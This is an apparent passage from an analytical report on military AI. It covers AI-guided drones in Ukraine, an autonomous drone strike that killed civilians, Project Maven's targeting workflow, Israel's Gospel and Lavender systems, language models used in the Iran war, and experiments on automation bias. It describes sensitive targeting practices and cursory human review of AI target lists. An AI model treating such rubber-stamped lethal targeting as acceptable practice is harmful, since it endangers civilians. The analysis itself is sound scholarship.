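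The two rates may also cover different flights. Terminal guidance starts only once a pilot has found the target, so a figure of 75 percent might leave out all the drones that crashed or got lost on the way. If half of all drones launched were lost that way, the success rate per launch would be about 38 percent.

Even then, armies would want the guidance because it lowers the cost of each hit. At an assumed price of $400, a drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $2,700 per hit. Adding a $100 guidance module cuts that to about $1,300 if the hit rate rises to 38 percent, and to under $700 if it rises to 75 percent. Training also gets cheaper, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

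Guidance seems to help a great deal when jamming would otherwise end the attack. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without guidance. It is much less certain how much guidance helps a good pilot with a clear signal.

### Which attacks were really autonomous

Attacks in which a person marks the target and the drone completes the attack on its own are well documented, and both sides now make them daily. Attacks in which the drone also selected the target are less well documented. As late as December 2025, The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission.

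The best-documented case is an explosion near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the explosion was caused by a Russian Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin on board. Its operators had sent it to the area, and Ukrainian investigators believe it then chose its own target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a nearby structure instead.

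The wreckage survived in unusually good condition. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the drone had no radio and that its makers had not encrypted the chip, so investigators could reconstruct what the software did. They found that it could recognise civilian objects such as fuel tanks and petrol stations. Without a radio, nobody could have steered the drone during the attack, though someone could have set a fixed target before launch. The recovered model and the missing radio together make it likely that the software selected the target. However, the examiners were Ukrainian, and the accounts in The Insider, ČT24 and elsewhere all rely on one New York Times investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

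An earlier claim is much weaker. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, relays a New Scientist interview in which Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that fully autonomous drones had found and killed people on the battlefield during a test about two years earlier. He said nobody could see video from the drones, which makes the claim hard to check. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but they did not establish that the drones were operating autonomously at the time or that they had killed anyone.

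A large number of AI-guided attacks does not prove that weapons are selecting targets without human approval. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet, a small attack aircraft with a range of over 200 km, can detect, track and attack targets on its own, but a person may still have approved each target. Its maker, Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, also builds the Bumblebee, whose software proposes targets for an operator to choose from (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

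### Air combat

Dogfighting is a much harder skill than hitting a truck, and narrow systems have learned it too. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held AlphaDogfight, a contest between programs from eight teams. The winning program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds in a simulator. It had learned by trial and error, much as the racing drone Swift did.

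The contest favoured the program in some ways. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to see or infer, and the only weapons were guns. It also made head-on attacks, which pilots are used to avoiding because air force training rules forbid them due to the danger of collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force moved the work to a modified F-16 called the X-62A. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h, and the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights show that AI can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but DARPA did not say who won, so the public evidence that AI beats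 fighter pilots comes from the simulator.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program by the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat beyond visual range. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Two prototypes of uncrewed American jets meant to accompany fighters also first flew that year. None of this requires a program to understand language or politics, so a ceiling on general ability would not restrict these uses.

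### Competition without frontier models

Each side in Ukraine has improved its drones mostly in response to the other's defences. Jammers defeated ordinary FPV drones, so engineers added terminal guidance or trailed a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, Russian military communities consider nets along the roads useless against Hornets and recommend interceptor drones instead. Ukraine has also automated interceptor drones. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) says that developers used over 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions to build the guidance for one of them, though its claim that the interceptor almost never misses deserves some suspicion.

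The United States buys from the same makers. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* reports that the US military gave Perennial Autonomy a $500 million contract in May 2026.

| Country | Production or procurement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 2 million drones built in 2024, when it began buying 10,000 with AI | CSIS |
| Ukraine | Over 50,000 Underdog modules delivered by the end of 2025 | The New York Times |
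| Ukraine | Tens of thousands of Bumblebees received by April 2026 | Rozouvan, from one source |
| Ukraine | Over 10,000 Hornets used in three months to September 2026 | Rozouvan, from one source |
| Russia | Over 1.5 million drones delivered to its forces in 2024 | President Putin's statement |
| Russia | Over 50,000 Shahed-type attack drones used since 2022 | StrategyPage |
| United States | 30,000 small attack drones in the first phase of a roughly $1 billion programme, with hundreds of thousands planned by 2027 | Pentagon plans |
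| China | Nearly a million small attack drones ordered for delivery by 2026 | Unconfirmed trade reports |

Most of these drones have no AI guidance, and the totals include both tiny quadcopters and aircraft that carry large warheads. The share with AI guidance is growing, but outsiders don't know exactly how fast. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 percent, but her estimate doesn't show how many were delivered.

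Competition over autonomous weapons doesn't depend on anyone training a better frontier model. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that AI-powered drones were at the centre of a new arms race and that Ukraine had to field them quickly or risk defeat. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition generally, because these wars show what works and spread that knowledge. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge.

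Controls on hardware have not stopped this. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resale markets supply it. CSIS found that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to copy.

### What narrow systems still get wrong

One can reasonably argue that better general models would matter after all. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which fool both software and people. Fog, darkness and dense city streets also cause trouble. CSIS claims in one place that AI detects decoys better than the human eye does, and in another that decoys confuse AI. Both are probably true at different times, since engineers keep retraining the models on new decoys.

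The tests are often easier than war. The New York Times watched an Underdog drone follow a car around farmland for half an hour without losing it, but this was in daylight, with no other traffic, branches or power lines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that such failures are hard to spot in advance because engineers can't fully see how the model decides. They also imagine a border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, an error that could escalate a conflict even if the system isn't highly capable.

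The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that existing drones can do the tasks they were trained for but cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without people. The Ukrainian officer who called current weapons brittle compared their development to climbing the Empire State Building and said his side was still on the first floor. A weapon that could search an unfamiliar city for days, tell a command post from a clinic and change its plan when the enemy moved would need something closer to general understanding.

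A ceiling might therefore slow the most capable autonomous weapons, depending on where it is set. A ceiling at the level of human experts would permit a model that recognised targets and adapted as well as a good pilot. The stricter limits proposed by Scher and colleagues would do more, because they would keep general-purpose models close to their current level and slow the development of the chips a drone would need to run them. Armies could still get around some of these limits by using existing large models to label footage to train small ones.

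Slower progress would not necessarily make war safer for civilians. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could already find and attack a petrol station, and better general understanding would mainly have helped it decide whether to attack. If a treaty froze general models while drone production kept growing, armies might field millions of weapons that attack reliably but are poor at distinguishing civilian from military targets. On the other hand, the drone's makers apparently trained it to recognise civilian objects, and a smarter weapon from the same makers might have found its way around the building.

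## Targeting, intelligence analysis and planning in recent wars

Since 2017, software has taken over a growing share of the staff work in the targeting cycle. It processes far more material than people can, but the few published accuracy figures do not suggest that its judgments are better than a trained analyst's.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, describes how it began. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, paid a startup $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This simple model was enough to win over the deputy secretary of defense.

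The first models went to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. Later versions sometimes helped. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the people watching had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. The two figures may measure different things, since a program can find most of the vehicles in a video even when most of its detections are false alarms.

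Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the program that soldiers now use, the Maven Smart System. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. An attack planned with it goes roughly like this:

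1. The system collects data such as drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Narrow computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects each mark.
4. For a confirmed target, another program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, by distance, fuel and time needed.
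5. A user chooses one, gets approval from the chain of command and sends the order in the same program.
6. Drones or satellites film the result, and the system stores the damage assessment.

Much of the time saved has little to do with how capable the models are. Staff previously copied information between eight or nine separate programs. Cukor said that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is right, software that gathered the data for them would let the same people analyse about 33 times as much, and a capability ceiling would not affect that gain.

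### Accuracy and staff numbers

In published tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The software did much worse in unfamiliar places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. These results are some years old. CSIS believes the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

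An army with more images than its analysts can search may still prefer software that is less accurate than they are. Suppose 1,000 images contain one target each, and the analysts have time to search 100 of them. At 84 percent accuracy, they find 84 targets. Software that searches all 1,000 at 60 percent finds 600. If half of its marks are wrong, it makes 1,200 marks, which the analysts then have to check. They can check them all in the time they would have spent searching 100 images if checking a mark takes a twelfth as long as searching an image. Even if they wrongly reject 16 percent of the real targets, they keep about 500, six times as many as they would have found alone. Because they check only the marks, they don't look for the 400 targets that the software missed.

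There are too few analysts to review all the images that satellites collect. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. Without software, mediocre as it is, nobody would look at most of these images.

The most quoted figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps did this in exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco interviewed people who had worked on the system but does not explain how the army measured performance. The hundredfold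 saving would presumably be smaller against a real enemy, but even a tenfold saving would be very large.

Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split this work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find "points of interest" for the Ukrainians, who could then decide whether to attack. Kraus puts the number of these points at 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

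### The war in Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) puts the attack at nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If US forces could already hit more than 500 targets in a day in 2003, the software can't have raised the possible number of strikes tenfold. It might have made staff ten times faster at preparing targets.

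The pace then fell. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The software presumably didn't get slower, so the supply of bombs, aircraft or worthwhile targets more likely set the limit, at least after the first days.

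Officials have confirmed that they used AI to gain speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. The tools' effect is much harder to determine, because the strike rate also depended on Iran's air defences and on target lists that planners had probably prepared years earlier, and there is no way to compare the result with the same war fought without Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed.

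On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Whether AI contributed to the mistake is unconfirmed. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told The New York Times that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause.

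Outdated maps can lead to deaths even without AI, but a faster campaign gives staff less time to notice the errors. If 1 percent of the entries in a target database were out of date, an army that attacked 1,000 targets from it in a day would hit about ten wrong places. Software could also look for such errors by comparing each entry with recent images. This is routine work for a human analyst, so a ban on superhuman systems would allow it.

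### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel uses an AI system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to find buildings and equipment to bomb. It searches surveillance data for patterns that resemble earlier targets and recommends new targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The Israeli air force had run out of targets in Gaza during the wars of 2014 and 2021. By mid-December 2023, about ten weeks into the next war, it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said the Gospel had selected many of them but did not give a number.

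Estimates of how much the Gospel sped up target-finding differ by about a factor of ten. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year previously, a 730-fold increase. An academic interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 intelligence officers would find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel found 200 in 10 to 12 days, making it 50 to 120 times as fast. Even the smaller speedup would remove a constraint on escalation, because a shortage of targets had limited earlier bombing campaigns.

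The software may also have been trained on unbalanced data. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found after the 2021 war that analysts had kept data on places they judged to be targets but discarded data on places they rejected. A program trained on such data has few examples of what not to attack. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

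The Israeli army's Lavender system identifies people as possible targets. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to check why the software had chosen someone, according to +972 Magazine. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was male (Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024). *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives the reported error rate as 10 percent, which the army found by checking a sample.

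The Israeli military denies most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts differ more over how people used the software than over the software itself. A database that combines intelligence on suspects could well produce a list of 37,000 names, but it matters more whether analysts really examined them. The broad agreement among six officers is fairly strong evidence that some analysts did not, though the officers' anonymity makes their accounts hard to check. The Guardian also published the story, but this is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared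 its material with the paper (Fortune, 2024).

If the reported figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed, or 10 percent, were listed wrongly. Checking whether the target was male would have caught very few of these errors if nearly everyone listed was a man. The figure of 3,700 is not the number killed, since the army did not attack everyone listed. The true number of errors could be higher or lower, because the size of the sample and the definition of a militant are not public.

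Even a low error rate among civilians can put thousands of men on the list by mistake. If the software screened, say, 500,000 men and correctly listed 33,300 militants, wrongly listing 3,700 of the other 466,700 would be an error rate of less than 1 percent. Halving that rate would still leave 1,850 men wrongly listed, so careful checking would matter even if the software were as accurate as a human expert.

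The next calculation shows how much work it would have taken to check the names if reviewers had worked eight hours a day for six weeks and reviewed each name once.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (as reported) | 206 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 19 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 220 |

Nineteen reviewers could have given every name ten minutes, 30 times as long as the officer described. The Israeli targeting directorate had hundreds of staff, so it could perhaps have spent even two hours on each name. The army therefore seems to have kept reviews short more because of its priorities than because there were too many names. One source defended the short reviews, saying that junior militants were not worth more staff time and that the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

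Even before the war, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, +972 Magazine reported. If officers did approve each name in 20 seconds, this was automated command with a human in the loop, and the software did not have to be superhuman.

The army's choices about where to attack and which bombs to use probably killed more civilians than the errors in the list. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked listed people so that the army could attack them at home, according to +972 Magazine. Sources said that the army often attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole houses and killed everyone inside. Many of the same deaths would have occurred even if the list had contained no errors.

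### Language models on classified networks

The systems described so far rely mostly on narrow models, and general-purpose models came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes Claude as widely deployed in national security agencies. Anthropic says Claude's military uses include intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

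Inside Maven, a language model lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns in thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Klare describes officers using it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and revise the list when damage reports come in, all within minutes. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which together would cut ten hours of work to 12 minutes. But the official gave no measurements, and the two gains may not apply to the same work.

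The best official evidence that a language model was used in the Iran war is a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. The US government submitted it in June 2026 to defend xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a civil rights organisation's lawsuit over gas turbines that power one of the company's data centres. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports Stanley's testimony that xAI's model Grok was in use within Maven, and that Maven had enabled US forces to attack 2,000 targets with 2,000 munitions in 96 hours.

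The statement is weaker evidence about Grok than some headlines suggested. Common Dreams credits Grok with enabling the 2,000 attacks, but Oman Observer and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* credit Maven. According to eWeek, the filing did not describe Grok as working independently. Stanley also had a reason to emphasise how much the military needed xAI.

Claude's role is equally unclear. The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, despite ending its contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on use. According to news reports, Claude was also used in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. CSIS can say only that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system. None of these accounts establishes that a language model chose a particular target or that a commander followed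 a plan it wrote.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants to use the models for more tasks. In January 2026, it published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). One project, Agent Network, would develop AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) for everything from planning campaigns to executing attacks. Another would give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading models. A board that meets monthly may waive requirements that slow adoption, unless they are set by law.

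The strategy presents military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and treats adopting and updating systems quickly as a decisive advantage. It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model reliably does what its users intend. The US Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its plans, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

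The Department of War wants to give soldiers new models within 30 days of their public release. A capability ceiling would interfere with this part of the strategy, since there would soon be no better models to deliver. Testers might benefit, because they could spend years learning how one model fails instead of starting again every few months. But the army could carry out the rest with existing models, and would still want to. General Christopher Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would leave the United States no choice, and that eventually everything would become automated.

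### Intelligence when analysts are no longer scarce

Predicting an attack is harder than finding a truck in a photograph. In *Raven Sentry*, Spahr (2024) describes an attempt to predict attacks that he took part in as an intelligence officer during the last years of the war in Afghanistan. The United States was withdrawing its troops and had fewer analysts to warn of attacks on government centres. His colleagues therefore trained a model on public records of earlier attacks, guided by patterns, some dating from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

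The model, Raven Sentry, monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data along with news and other public information. It looked for unusual events, such as movement along old insurgent routes or people behaving as if they expected trouble. It then adjusted the risk for the conditions attackers preferred, which were temperatures above 4°C, little moonlight and no rain. When several signs pushed the risk over a threshold, it issued a warning for a place and a period. An analyst compared the warning with other intelligence before anyone acted on it.

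By October 2020, analysts put the model's accuracy at about 70 percent. In tests involving more than 41 attacks in five provinces, it usually gave more than 48 hours' warning. Spahr does not define accuracy or say how many warnings were false, and the team deliberately accepted false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening. The number of false alarms matters because a program that issued a warning every day would have caught every attack. Without that number, or analysts' predictions of the same attacks, the results can't show whether the model was better than people, only that it could process much more material than the remaining analysts.

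Raven Sentry was also a narrow system that predated current language models. The case for using those models in intelligence rests mainly on descriptions of their abilities by officials and vendors, with no figures for how often the models are right. A useful test would be to give a model and a group of analysts the same secret reports on the same day, ask both what would happen next and score the answers later. Success on public questions about elections or prices would be weaker evidence, because no enemy is trying to deceive the forecaster on those questions.

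Software with mediocre accuracy can still find a target if it searches often. Suppose a program has a 60 percent chance of finding a mobile missile launcher each time it searches an image that contains one. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 99 percent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because camouflage that works once will probably work again. Each search also adds false alarms. Still, launchers survive partly because no enemy has enough analysts to examine every road every day. Software that could search that often would weaken this protection and, with it, nuclear deterrence.

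A similar shortage has limited surveillance of people. Internal documents obtained by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in 2026 describe a set of ten cameras that lets one aircraft watch up to 80 square kilometres. Five such aircraft could cover the whole Gaza Strip, an area of about 365 square kilometres. Separate software aboard Israeli drones classifies camera footage and selects what to send to commanders. Amodei warns that AI can also combine individually harmless data, such as records of someone's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of that person's life.

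An army with few analysts has to choose whom they investigate. An official who had worked on earlier Israeli operations in Gaza told The Guardian that the military used not to bomb the homes of junior Hamas members, but that he believed it now attacked the homes of suspected members of any rank. The software made it practical to look for thousands of people whom nobody would previously have spent weeks investigating, but it did not make the decision to attack junior members' homes.

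### Whether these systems spare civilians

There is a serious argument that AI could reduce civilian deaths. The algorithm that detected a person in the bushes could as easily have detected a child. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone killed ten civilians in a strike planned without Maven. A member of the Maven team claimed that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011.

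The Israeli military makes a similar claim for the Gospel. One of its officials also described software that estimated how many civilians remained in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. Such a tool could save lives if commanders waited for green. They could also use it to approve a strike with a known number of civilians inside, so its effect depends on the limits they set.

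These claims come mostly from people who built or used the systems, and nobody can check what would otherwise have happened in Kabul. Kraus quotes a Google engineer who complained that people always promise AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus thinks the complaint is a little unfair, since software can clearly detect civilians whom people miss, but he considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

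The total number of mistakes depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If an army makes 100 strikes a day and 10 percent hit the wrong target, it makes ten mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the army make 300 strikes a day, the number of mistakes rises to 15. A commander could instead use the time saved to check targets more carefully. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 20 reviewers working eight-hour days could have spent 28 minutes on every target.

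To find out which effect is larger, investigators would need records of what the software displayed and what the reviewer did before each strike, along with an independent count of the dead. The campaigns in Gaza and Iran differed in their targets, their bombs and how close civilians lived to the targets, so comparing civilian deaths in the two would not show which effect is larger. The detailed records are mostly secret. The Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from journalists' freedom of information requests, and it classifies the project's budget.

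## Experiments on people who supervise or face automated systems

Records of a war rarely show what a reviewer would have decided without the software. An experimenter can find out by asking people for their own answer, then showing them a machine's answer and seeing whether they change their minds. Because the experimenter also knows which answers are right, this is a good way to study whether command can become automated while a person still approves every decision. Other experiments test how people would respond to a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out, or to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

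### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst might miss a target that Maven did not mark.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

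A heavy workload encourages automation bias because checking takes effort and the machine's answer is already on the screen. Time pressure has a similar effect, since a reviewer with one minute can't look through the other intelligence on a target. Shared responsibility probably matters too. An officer who wrongly follows the software can point out that the army tested and approved it, but one who wrongly overrules it is alone in the mistake. The experiments below varied time pressure, but none measured the effect of shared responsibility.

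None of this requires a machine that is better than the person using it. But a machine's good record does make people less careful, because someone who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks has little reason to keep looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

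### What a careful reviewer is worth

Suppose software nominates 100 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong ones, a careless reviewer rejects 50%, and both approve all the right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations a day | Wrong targets approved a day | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Careless | 10 | 5 | 5.3% |
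| Careful | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Careless, with better software | 5 | 2.5 | 2.6% |

Over 30 days, the careless reviewer approves 150 wrong targets and the careful one approves 30. Their superiors might not notice the difference, because the careless reviewer approves 95% of all nominations and the careful one approves 91%.

Halving the software's errors helps less than replacing the careless reviewer with a careful one. If the improvement made a careful reviewer careless, the number of wrong targets approved would rise from 1 a day to 2.5.

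Algorithm aversion, too, can lead to errors, because reviewers may reject correct nominations. If the careful reviewer also rejected a fifth of these, the army would lose 18 real targets a day, and a commander in a hurry might prefer the careless reviewer.

### Nine countries and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples represented the general population, except in China and Russia, where they represented city dwellers.

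Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as its wing and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn chose all this at random, along with whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

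Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted them about half the time, so they changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements. The share would be lower if they sometimes changed an answer that matched the advice.

How much people relied on the AI depended on what they knew about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after getting advice from the AI.

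| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand something. The drop in reliance at high scores is less certain than the rise at low scores, because few people scored high. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined 0-to-1 scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

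The other effects were modest. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching answers after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants also did barely better than chance on their own, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will follow an adviser no better than they are, but weaker evidence about trained analysts, who have more reason to trust themselves.

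### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Only about half of these rounds contained wrong advice. In those rounds, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

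The cadets' rate of automation bias was close to that of the careful reviewer in the example, who approves 10% of wrong nominations, but it leaves out cases where a cadet had already given the wrong answer before receiving wrong advice. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they were wrong from the start 23% of the time and ended with the wrong answer in about 31% of the rounds with wrong advice. That would put them between the careful reviewer and the careless one.

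Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias. This result probably comes from how they counted. Correct advice appeared in only about half the rounds, so these figures would mean people rejected it nine times out of ten. They counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so people who were right from the start and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting it.

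The cadets paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The cadets were also more sceptical about AI than the civilians were. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

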